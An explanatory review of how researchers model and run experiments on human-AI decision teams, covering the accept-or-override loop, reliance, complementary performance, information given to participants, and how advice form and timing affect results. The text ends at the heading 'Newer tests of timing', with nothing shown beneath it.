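# Decision-Support Loop Models of Human-AI Teams in User Studies

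## The four-step loop and the terms used to study it

A decision-support loop is a model of how a person and an AI system work through a series of decisions. A case arrives, the AI suggests an answer, the person makes the final decision, and the team gains or loses something from the outcome. Then the next case arrives. Researchers use the model to study AI-advised decision making, where an AI recommends and a human decides, in fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring, lending and criminal justice. The person and the AI count as a team because the result depends on how often each is right and on whether the person follows the AI when they should.

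Many experiments use some form of this loop. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teaming. Thirty-four of them paired one human with one AI, and in 18 studies the human accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision. The search covered only papers with "human-AI team" or a variant in the title or keywords, so experiments published under other labels, such as "AI-assisted decision-making", were not counted.

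### The readmission example

In the usual example, a doctor about to send a patient home from hospital must decide whether to enrol the patient in a special outpatient programme, which is expensive but makes a return to hospital less likely. A classifier, which is a machine-learning program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days and recommends the programme if it predicts a return. The doctor then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

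*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) builds its account of AI-advised decision making around this case. A workshop paper from the same group, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), adds that the classifier is right about 95% of patients and that the doctor, after a year of working with it, has formed a rule of thumb that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. Much of the research on the loop concerns how people form such rules and how good the rules are.

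Both papers write the cycle as four steps, which the team repeats in every round t:

- **S1.** The environment supplies an input, xₜ.
- **S2.** The AI, which may be wrong, suggests an action, h(xₜ).
- **S3.** The human makes a decision, uₜ.
- **S4.** The environment returns a reward, rₜ. Its size depends on the human's decision, on the best action yₜ (which the human could not see when deciding), and on other costs of the decision, such as the time it took.

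The reward is rₜ = r(uₜ, yₜ, cₜ), where cₜ stands for those other costs. The team's performance over T rounds is the cumulative reward, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. In the hospital, x is the information in the patient's record, h(x) is "enrol" or "do not enrol", u is what the doctor does, and y is what would have been best for the patient.

The AI's suggestion affects the reward R only through u, the human's decision. A classifier that is right about every patient therefore adds nothing to the team's score if the doctor ignores it. The team can still benefit a good deal from a classifier with a known weakness if the doctor overrides it at the right moments. Improving the classifier's accuracy, meaning how often h(x) equals y, thus does not guarantee better team performance. Because the reward also includes a cost term, a doctor who works up every case from scratch might reach the right decision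 each time and still score below a colleague who accepts the suggestion where it is reliable and saves the effort for the other cases.

The notation shows two simplifications. The function h has no time index, so the classifier is the same in round 100 as in round 1, while the person can learn. In S3, Bansal and colleagues allow the person only to accept or override the suggestion. They acknowledge that a suggestion can also shift what a person believes without settling the matter, but leave that case to later work.

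### Where the model came from

One of the loop's two older relatives is the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up that Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced to psychology in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they wanted to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly dealt with groups of equals, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither fits someone who consults a lawyer or a financial adviser, because the client makes the decision and the adviser only offers an opinion. In the judge-advisor system, the "judge" usually forms a first opinion, receives the advisor's opinion, and then gives a final answer.

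Human-AI researchers borrowed the judge-advisor system's unequal roles and its way of measuring influence, which is to compare a person's answers before and after advice. Experimenters now routinely put an AI in the advisor's place. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AIs, calls the system a classic framework and follows its three stages, in which participants make their own prediction, receive AI advice and then make a final decision. This answer-first design adds a step to the S1 to S4 loop by recording what the person thought before seeing the advice.

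The loop is also related to signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. An automated alarm sounds when a noisy reading passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an operator may check the data after an alarm and then confirm or reject it. They modelled the operator and the alarm as two detectors on separate channels with partly correlated noise. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm by itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this choice does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together, because the result depends heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacts with the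 threshold. The gap between h's accuracy and R expresses the same point, which Sorkin and Woods published 34 years before the loop.

The 2019 version added learning from round to round. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020. In the typical laboratory study it describes, the advisor is an anonymous stranger whom the participant has not dealt with before and will not deal with again, and any payment for performance comes at the end of the experiment. In the loop, the person receives a reward in every round and can use it to learn when the AI is worth following.

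Earlier studies had already used feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite several judge-advisor experiments in which people relied more on advisors with a better track record. But a track record gives only an overall impression of an advisor, whereas the doctor's rule about elderly patients depends on the case, so the doctor may accept one suggestion from a classifier and be wary of the next. To study such conditional rules, Bansal and colleagues needed to describe both where the AI fails and where the person thinks it fails.

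### Error boundary and mental model

The error boundary separates the inputs on which the AI is right from those on which it is wrong. Formally, it is a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, which returns T when the suggestion is the correct action for that input and F when it is not. If a classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary surrounds that one group. The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends the programme from those for whom it does not. A classifier can recommend the programme correctly for one patient and wrongly for the next, so the two boundaries need not coincide anywhere.

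Accuracy measures how often the AI fails, but not which cases it fails on. Two classifiers can both be right 95% of the time, even though one fails on a group that any doctor could recognise and the other fails on patients with nothing visible in common. A doctor can learn to anticipate only the first classifier's errors.

The mental model is the person's beliefs about where the AI is right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues define it as a function too, m: x′ → {T, F}, where T marks the inputs on which the person expects the AI to be correct. The input is written x′ because the person may see different features of the case from those the AI uses. Psychologists use the term more broadly. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) includes all of a person's beliefs about the system and their expectations about what will happen when they use it. The narrow definition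 leaves out most of these, but it lets researchers compare m with f case by case.

The comparison can go wrong in two ways. If m gives T where f gives F, the person follows a wrong suggestion, which is called over-reliance. If m gives F where f gives T, the person rejects a right one, which is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, uses these common names. The same names can also describe how often a person follows the AI overall, rather than on which cases, and that meaning requires a different calculation.

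### Trust and reliance

Bansal and colleagues often write that the human "trusts" a recommendation when they mean that the human accepts it. Research on automation had already separated the two ideas. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the loop means following the AI's suggestion. Researchers can observe it clearly only when the suggestion differs from the person's own answer, because when the two agree, the final decision is the same whether or not the person considered the suggestion.

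Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Something can interfere at each link. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also influence what people do. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting people's decisions.

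In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' use of an AI assistant's advice did not match their ratings of its reliability. Students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with the assistant and could revise their answers. They learned the correct answer after each discussion. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of the group switched to its answer. Afterwards, the group rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, based on how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

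The gap between trust and reliance is smaller than it first looks. The student had felt especially unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. The rating also came after the decision. Trust and reliance were still connected, since a group whose assistant had been right in the first four discussions rated it higher, at 4.1, and switched far more often, at 95%. Still, a researcher who saw only the other group's rating of 2.5 would not have guessed that most of its students had just taken the assistant's advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar split outside the loop in interviews with students, who doubted AI answers, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily.

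### Complementary performance

The usual hope for a human-AI team is complementary performance, which means that the team does better than either the human or the AI would alone. In the loop, the team's R must be higher than both of their separate scores.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor working alone decides correctly for 80 patients in 100, the classifier for 90, and the doctor with the classifier's advice for 88. The advice helped the doctor, but the hospital would have done better by following the classifier every time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses four terms for these situations: augmentation when AI assistance improves the human's decisions, impairment when it makes them worse, automation when the AI should replace the human, and complementarity when the assisted human beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar note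 that assisted humans have beaten unassisted ones in many studies, mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by following it.

If the team in the example chooses between the doctor's and the classifier's answers, it can pass 90 only if the doctor is right about some of the ten patients the classifier gets wrong. If the doctor is right about six of them, choosing the right answer every time would bring the team to 96. Steyvers and Kumar separate two kinds of failure. In the first, complementary performance was never possible, because the human's and the AI's errors overlap too much or one partner is far more accurate than the other. In the second, it was possible, but the person relied on the AI in the wrong cases. A low team score alone isn't enough to tell which failure occurred, and a better mental model helps only with the second.

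### What the loop assumes

Four assumptions keep the model simple enough to run as an experiment. First, one person decides without discussing the case with other people, so each round has a single u. Second, the person receives one suggestion per case. A conversation like the ones in Jones and colleagues' experiment, which averaged about six messages, fits S2 only if we treat the whole exchange as a single piece of advice. Third, each case has a correct answer y, which the experimenter knows. Fourth, the reward arrives immediately, before the next case.

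The readmission example does not fit the last two well. A 30-day prediction takes up to 30 days to check, and by then the doctor has discharged many other patients. If a patient joins the programme and stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the programme worked or the patient never needed it. Jones and colleagues expect such difficulties to be common outside the laboratory, where feedback may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. Their results suggest that much depends on S4. When they repeated the experiment without telling students the correct answers, an assistant with a record of wrong advice was as persuasive as one with a record of right advice.

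## The input: what the person and the AI each know

In practice, the person and the AI see different parts of the case x supplied in step S1 of the loop, although the notation treats x as one thing. A doctor may notice that a patient seems confused about their tablets, while the classifier works only from the hospital record. The classifier, however, reflects patterns in thousands of past discharges that no single doctor has seen. Researchers therefore have to specify the information structure of an experiment as well as its cases. The information structure is what each party sees and how that relates to the correct answer y. It determines whether the team can do better than either member alone, and whether a researcher can fairly call a participant's decision a mistake.

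### The five parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, used statistical decision theory and information economics to define a decision problem. Their definition has five parts, given here in the loop's notation:

- **Uncertain state.** The fact that the person does not know when deciding, y.
- **Signal.** Everything the person sees about the case, v. In the loop this includes both the visible features x′ and the AI's suggestion h(x).
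- **Data-generating model.** The joint probability π(v, y), which gives how often each signal occurs together with each state.
- **Action.** The person's decision u, chosen from a stated set of options.
- **Scoring rule.** The reward r(u, y) for each combination of action and state.

Adding up π over all signals gives the prior, which is the probability of each state before the person has seen anything about the case. Once the person has seen v, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

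P(y | v) = π(v, y) / Σ π(v, y′), with the sum taken over every possible state y′.

The best decision is the action with the highest expected score under these probabilities. A problem is well defined if a perfectly rational person could find that action from the information given in the experiment. Real participants don't have to reason this way, but they must be given that information.

### The flight-booking example

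Hullman and colleagues illustrate the definition with a study in which people decide whether to book flights. The state is whether the flight will be delayed. The signal is an AI's prediction and features such as the origin, the carrier and recent delays. The payoff for booking a flight is 0.5 if it leaves on time and -1 if it is delayed. The payoff for turning a flight down is -0.5 if it leaves on time and 0.8 if it is delayed.

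If q is the probability of a delay, the expected score is 0.5 − 1.5q for booking and −0.5 + 1.3q for not booking. Booking is therefore better only when q is below about 36%. A participant who puts the chance of a delay at 40% should not book the flight, even though it will probably leave on time.

To estimate q, the participant needs to know something about π. The full joint distribution over many features is too large to explain, so Hullman and colleagues suggest showing participants a set of labelled flights before the trials begin, each with its features, the AI's prediction and the outcome. Suppose there are 100 such flights, of which 30 were delayed. The AI predicted a delay for 24 of those 30 and for 14 of the 70 that were on time. Ignoring the features, a participant can work out that 63% of the flights with a predicted delay were delayed (24 of 38), compared with 10% of the others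 (6 of 62), so the best policy is to follow the AI.

The AI in this example is right about 80 flights in 100, but the participant could not have decided what to do from that figure alone. Suppose instead that only 5 of the 100 flights were delayed, and that the AI predicted a delay for 4 of them and for 19 of the 95 that were on time. It is still right about 80 flights, but only 4 of the 23 flights with a predicted delay (17%) were late, so the participant should book all 23.

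Participants in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) judged how likely it was that each of 50 cell images showed a blast (an immature blood cell), and saw the true cell type after every answer. The researchers then introduced an AI and told participants that it was about 94% accurate on similar images. From the first 50 images, participants could learn how common blasts were and how good their own judgement was, but not where the AI fails, because those images came without AI predictions.

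An experimenter can also avoid the need for a prior by showing participants the probability that the AI's prediction is right, given both the flight's features and the prediction itself. The description has to state what the probability is conditional on, because participants cannot tell this from a label like "the model's confidence".

### What 46 studies told their participants

Many published experiments leave out this kind of information. Hullman and colleagues audited 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with perceptions or with matters such as taste in music, which have no correct answer. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, seven in every condition and three in some. Twenty-five did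 not, and four described their instructions too vaguely to judge. *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper by Bansal and colleagues that set out the four-step loop, was among the seven that gave enough information in every condition.

The two coders split the studies and discussed only the difficult ones, so a single person judged many of them. The sample also ends in 2021 and may not describe current practice. Still, the shortfall is large. The audit also found that only seven of the 39 studies consistently analysed decisions with the scoring rule they had used to pay participants. Some studies gave participants the AI's accuracy on a separate test set even though its accuracy on the cases in the experiment was different.

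When participants lack information they need, they have to guess, which makes it hard to show that they are biased. Suppose an experimenter tells participants that the flight AI is 80% accurate but not how common delays are. One participant assumes that 30 in 100 flights are delayed and turns down every flight with a predicted delay. Another assumes 5 in 100 and books those flights. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions. But if delays are common in the experimenter's sample, the second participant will seem to under-rely on the AI, and if they are rare, the first will seem to over-rely on it. The experimenter cannot tell from the data whether a participant reasoned badly or made a sensible guess that did not match the sample.

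Such a study can still support other conclusions. If the experimenter randomly gives half the participants an explanation of each prediction, and that half follows wrong predictions more often, the explanations changed people's behaviour. But the experimenter cannot conclude that the behaviour was biased, because neither group could have known the best decision.

Supplying more information may not change decisions much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. The researchers told half of them that the AI was right about 76% of the time overall, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. These participants revised their estimates much as the others did, and their final accuracy was no different. Neither group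 was told that half the people in the photographs were over 21, so even the better-informed group had to guess the prior. The case against loose claims of bias still holds, because it concerns what researchers can conclude from people's decisions, whether or not fuller instructions would have changed them.

For the same reason, researchers should judge a person's decisions against the score of an ideal decision-maker, which is the best that anyone could have done with the same information. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry. In the first set of labelled flights, a participant who always follows the AI has the best available policy but gets 20 flights in 100 wrong. Scoring only against what happened would count those 20 as over-reliance, in the sense of following a wrong suggestion, although the participant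 could not have known from the predictions which 20 to reject. Researchers still need the actual outcomes to calculate what the team earned.

### When a team can beat both its members

Even a perfectly informed participant cannot always improve on the AI, but improvement is possible when the human is right on questions the AI gets wrong. Suppose a human and an AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If both are right on 60 and each alone is right on another 20, someone who always picked the correct answer of the two would score 100.

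But the person has to know which answer to pick on the 40 questions where the two disagree. Without a cue, they would get 20 of these right by always keeping their own answer, 20 by always taking the AI's, and 20 on average by tossing a coin. With the 60 questions that both get right, the total is 80, the same as either scores alone. A cue that identifies the right party three times in four would raise the total to 90.

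The opportunity also depends on how the person's and the AI's errors overlap, which cannot be determined from their accuracy figures alone. The table shows three pairs in which the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time.

| When errors occur | Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Both wrong | Score with perfect selection | Score with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
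| Independently | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 80 |
| Always on the same questions | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives a general condition for a team that weights the two parties differently from one kind of case to another. Let H and A be the average losses of the human and the algorithm, with the algorithm at least as good on average, and let w be the weight on the human. The team beats both parties when

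(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δ_A − δ_H),

where δ_A and δ_H are the amounts by which each party's loss on that kind of case differs from its own average. In the 80-of-100 example, H equals A and the left side is zero, so any tendency to put more weight on the human where the AI does relatively badly is enough. As the AI pulls ahead of the human, the left side grows, and the weights have to track the two parties' strengths more closely.

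Confidence can be a misleading cue even when it is calibrated, meaning that events called 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities from different parties into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always defer to the same party, though these may let another party overrule it if that other party is completely certain.

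Suppose an AI is 95% sure about each of 100 patients and is right about 95 of them. If the doctor disagrees with it about exactly the five it gets wrong, siding with the AI because it is more confident gives the wrong answer every time they disagree. The AI's confidence is accurate on average but not for the cases where the doctor disagrees. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule based on confidence may still work well in a particular hospital. Establishing that it does requires either data on both parties' answers and the outcomes, or grounds to believe that their errors are independent.

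*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a similar result for numerical forecasts. If a decision-maker knows exactly how the human's forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the truth are related, any new information in the AI's forecast can help. If the decision-maker doesn't know how closely the AI tracks the truth, a gain is much easier to guarantee when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, meaning the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the human. If the errors are positively correlated, guaranteeing a gain requires a stronger AI or a weaker human.

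One study found that human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on a forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of survey experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even for the survey predictions, where the correlation became negative, combining human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

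A less accurate partner can sometimes add more to a team than a more accurate one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared possible partners for the AI model Sonnet 4.6. On seven of eight datasets, committees of unassisted people were right in more of the cases Sonnet got wrong than a second AI model was, although the committees were less accurate overall than either model. Pairing Sonnet with a committee could therefore improve accuracy, but the team would need to know when to prefer the committee's answer.

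Two sources that agree can also provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. A positive finding from only one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they work from independent evidence and both find the disease, the chance is 83.1%. If both had read the same scan in the same way, the second finding would add almost nothing. The example doesn't show how people actually combine overlapping information.

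### Measuring what one party adds to the other

Researchers can measure this kind of opportunity before they run a team experiment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the value of a piece of information by how much it could improve on the decisions a person already makes. Let B(·) be the best expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in the brackets. The human-complementary value of the AI's suggestion is then

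B(y^H, h(x)) − B(y^H),

where y^H is the human's own answer. The idea is that any information the person has used will show up in their answers. To estimate the value, the researchers train one statistical model to predict the correct answer from the human's answers alone and another to predict it from the human's answers and the AI's suggestion together. They then work out the best decision under each model and compare the average payoffs.

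In the 80-of-100 example, if yes and no answers are equally reliable, this value is zero when each correct answer earns one point, because seeing the AI's answer never makes it worth switching. The value is positive if the task is to state a probability and the penalty is the squared error. With only the human's answer, the best forecast always gives that answer an 80% chance of being right, and the average penalty is 0.16. With both answers, an ideal forecaster can be certain when they agree and say 50% when they disagree, which lowers the average penalty to 0.10. The value of an AI's suggestion therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on what the AI knows.

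This global measure averages over all cases. Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level measure, the expected gain from one particular signal, such as a predicted price of $134,900, on the cases where that signal occurs. They used it to adapt SHAP, a common method that explains a prediction by dividing it among the input features. Their version instead divides the prediction's complementary value, which highlights the features through which the AI adds to the information people already use.

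The researchers tested both measures with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had more than twice the complementary value by the same percentage measure.

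The first AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping 95% intervals. The gap was much wider when the new highlighting was added to the ordinary SHAP explanation, at 6.94 points against 5.31. For the first AI, adding the highlighting also reduced errors more than the ordinary explanation alone (5.88) or no explanation (5.96). If the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that the second AI helped slightly more without the highlighting, by about 6.3 points against 5.9. The experiment is therefore better evidence for pointing people to complementary information than for choosing an AI by its complementary value alone. The measure of complementary value gives an upper limit, and people may fall well short of it.

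Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier study of deepfake videos and found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

### Choosing the features, the cases and the AI

Hiding features from one party can create room for a team gain. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) uses the term "unobservables" for features that affect the outcome but are missing from the AI's data. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), participants made 25 hiring decisions knowing only the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone would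 let an ideal decision-maker get 76% of the decisions right. Participants could consult a chart showing how role, personality and ability were related, so the problem was well defined even though neither side had all the information.

Unaided participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time. With recommendations from the algorithm that was most accurate alone, they reached 76.2%, about the same as that algorithm's own accuracy. A second algorithm gave the best advice for only the sales and communications applicants, because participants could recognise without help that the engineering applicants were all good. Its recommendations differed from the first algorithm's for just one of the five personality types. With this advice, participants reached 81.6%, better than unaided people or the best algorithm alone.

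The amount of hidden information also affects what kind of gain is possible. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which a human and a model shared some of ten features and divided the rest equally. The more features they shared, the less there was to gain from blending their judgements on the same case, and the more there was to gain from relying on the human for some cases and the model for others. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject a suggestion may therefore miss some of the gain from hidden features.

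The choice of cases determines the prior, the AI's accuracy within the experiment, and the number of disagreements. Suppose an experimenter adds extra AI errors to a 20-case study to give people more wrong suggestions to reject. An AI with 80% accuracy on its test data might then be right on only 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%. A participant who believes the 80% figure and follows the AI will look over-reliant because of how the cases were sampled. The experimenter could avoid this by stating the AI's accuracy on the selected cases.

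The AI's accuracy relative to the participants' also matters. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people judged 61.8% of the photographs correctly alone and 66.2% with advice, while the AI was right about 76.3%. The AI was more accurate than 98.4% of participants had been before they saw its advice, so almost all of them could have improved by copying it. This design suits studies of how people revise their beliefs, but it makes complementary performance hard to achieve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on most of its datasets, where the cases that only the AI got right far outnumbered those that only the humans got right. People gain less by copying the AI when the two are closer in accuracy. In the hiring experiment, unaided participants were only about 6.5 percentage points behind the best algorithm. Participants with the most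 helpful advice reached 81.6%, more than they could have reached by copying any of the algorithms, which is better evidence that people used what each side knew.

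## The AI suggestion: its form, its timing and whether to show it

Two experiments with the same cases and the same AI can reach different results if they present the suggestion h(x) differently in step S2. The suggestion can be an answer alone or an answer with a score or a reason, and it can come from a working model or a script. Participants can see it immediately, after answering on their own, or only in some cases.

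### Labels, scores and explanations

The simplest suggestion is a label such as "enrol" or "do not enrol". Labels make agreement easy to count, because the person's decision either matches the label or doesn't. But a classifier gives the same label whether it puts the chance of readmission at 51% or 99%. Participants can't tell these cases apart, so a study may record over-reliance that a confidence score would have prevented.

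Showing a score with the AI's suggestion doesn't always help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 75 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants saw the AI's label, "match" or "mismatch", for every pair, and a similarity score for half of them. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but only because participants did better on pairs that the AI had judged correctly. The score was also easy to misread, because it measured resemblance, not the chance of a match. The AI labelled a pair a "match" only if it scored above 60%, so a pair that scored 58% was labelled a "mismatch".

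Researchers can add an explanation to an AI's advice to test whether reasons help people reject wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues added highlighted words to an AI's judgements of reviews in a 2021 experiment. But an explanation can also draw attention to parts of the case the person had overlooked, and it may make the advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations improved performance, made no difference or increased over-reliance. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a group that sees the same advice without the explanation, and ideally another that sees an uninformative explanation.

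### Real and simulated advice

When participants see a real model's mistakes, what they learn about its error boundary may carry over to its use outside the laboratory. But a good model makes few mistakes. The face-matching model was wrong about only 14 of the 198 pairs it classified, and a typical block of 40 pairs contained three wrong predictions. Estimates of over-reliance therefore depend on a few pairs, and one unusually deceptive pair can shift them.

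With simulated advice, the experimenter sets the error rate and chooses which cases the "AI" gets wrong. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered an experiment of this kind for people with leadership responsibility. One group answers three cases, sees a pre-written AI message after each answer and may revise. The other group gets a message only in the third case. Because the messages are fixed, a difference between the groups in that case can't come from a language model wording its advice differently. But mistakes that an experimenter invents may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's, so results from simulated advice are weak evidence of how well people would detect real mistakes.

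Some researchers alter a real model's output instead. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, criticises an experiment that led participants to believe an AI was 85% accurate. The researchers had reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 test cases, so it was right only 58% of the time. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. The objection is sound, because following the AI may have been the best policy for participants who believed it was 85% accurate.

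Researchers can isolate the effect of how a model is described by changing the description, even falsely, while keeping the advice the same. In their paper on design factors, Kokje and colleagues gave 94 participants predictions from one model, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants' own accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

### What each order of events can measure

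Many experiments show the suggestion together with the case. This is how much real software works, and it takes less time, but it leaves no record of the person's own answer, y^H. If a doctor enrols a patient whom the classifier also recommended, the researcher can't tell whether the advice affected the decision.

A comparison group that sees no advice can partly show how people would have decided without it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses such groups to estimate how often people accept advice they would otherwise have disagreed with. Suppose 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, but only 25% of those who see its advice do. The advice seems to have led 15 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 37.5%, to agree. This is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people moved towards the AI and how many moved away.

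The answer-first design directly records how each person's response changes after seeing the AI's suggestion. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale with both their first and final answers, so the ratings can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. Participants also had to pick out the features highlighted in the explanation accompanying the AI's prediction, to show they had read it. The study therefore measured how advice influenced people who had read it, whereas a busy user might skip it.

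Asking for an answer first may also change how people use the advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may accept a correction more easily after thinking the case through. Finding out requires randomly assigning people to answer before or after they see the advice.

### Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) ran such a test in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, with 531 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read short descriptions of offenders from Pennsylvania and predicted whether police had rearrested each one within three years of release, which happened in 42% of cases. For each offender, they gave both a probability from 0 to 100% and a yes-or-no answer. The AI, a statistical model, was right about 66% of the time.

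Each participant judged 40 offenders. For the first 14, they had no AI and learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they saw the AI's estimate but did not learn the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 260 people to see the estimate at once and 271 to answer both questions first, see the estimate and then revise their answers. In the fortieth case, everyone saw the estimate at once, and the groups did not differ substantially.

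Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $5 for the 25 cases with AI advice. The bonus depended on the yes-or-no answer in 12 of these cases and on the probability in the other 13. In the answer-first group only the revised answers counted, but the researchers did not tell participants this, because they wanted people to take their first answers seriously too.

The order made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 57.4% when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 57.6% when they answered first. Each group gave more than 6,000 answers. If we treat these as independent, as the researchers did, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. A large advantage for either order is therefore unlikely on this task, but a small one is possible.

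The answer-first group's final probabilities were closer to the AI's estimate than those of people who saw it at once, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had expected anchoring, in which an early number pulls later estimates towards it, to keep the immediate-display group closer. The answer-first group's probabilities were on average 18.8 points from the AI's estimate before they saw it and 13.3 points after revision, compared with 16.1 points for the immediate-display group. If the first answers show what both groups would have said unaided, the same advice moved people about twice as far in the answer-first design (5.5 points against 2.7). A researcher who measures influence with an answer-first design may therefore overstate the effect that the advice would have in software that displays it immediately.

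When an estimate above 50% is counted as a yes, however, final answers agreed with the AI's 65.4% of the time in both groups. The answer-first group changed about 10% of its yes-or-no answers, but many of these changes were away from the AI's answer, so its agreement with the AI rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

The form of the advice may be part of the reason. Participants saw only the AI's probability, and they did not convert probabilities into answers consistently. They predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases where they put its chance below 50%. Someone could lower an estimate from 60% to 45% after seeing the AI's and still predict re-arrest. The AI had a good deal of influence on participants' probabilities but little on their yes-or-no answers, so the influence a study found would have depended on which of the two it recorded.

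Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who answered alone first felt freer to accept help, while those who saw the AI's estimate immediately wanted to show that they weren't just copying it. Alternatively, the answer-first group may have noticed how close the AI's estimates were to their own and come to trust it more, although they did not report significantly more trust. The experiment did not test either explanation.

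The participants were not judges and spent a median of 10 seconds on each judgement. The AI had all the information they had and more, so they had little to add. The result also conflicts with an earlier finding by Green and Chen (2019) that people predicted better when they recorded an answer before seeing the algorithm's.

### Newer tests of timing

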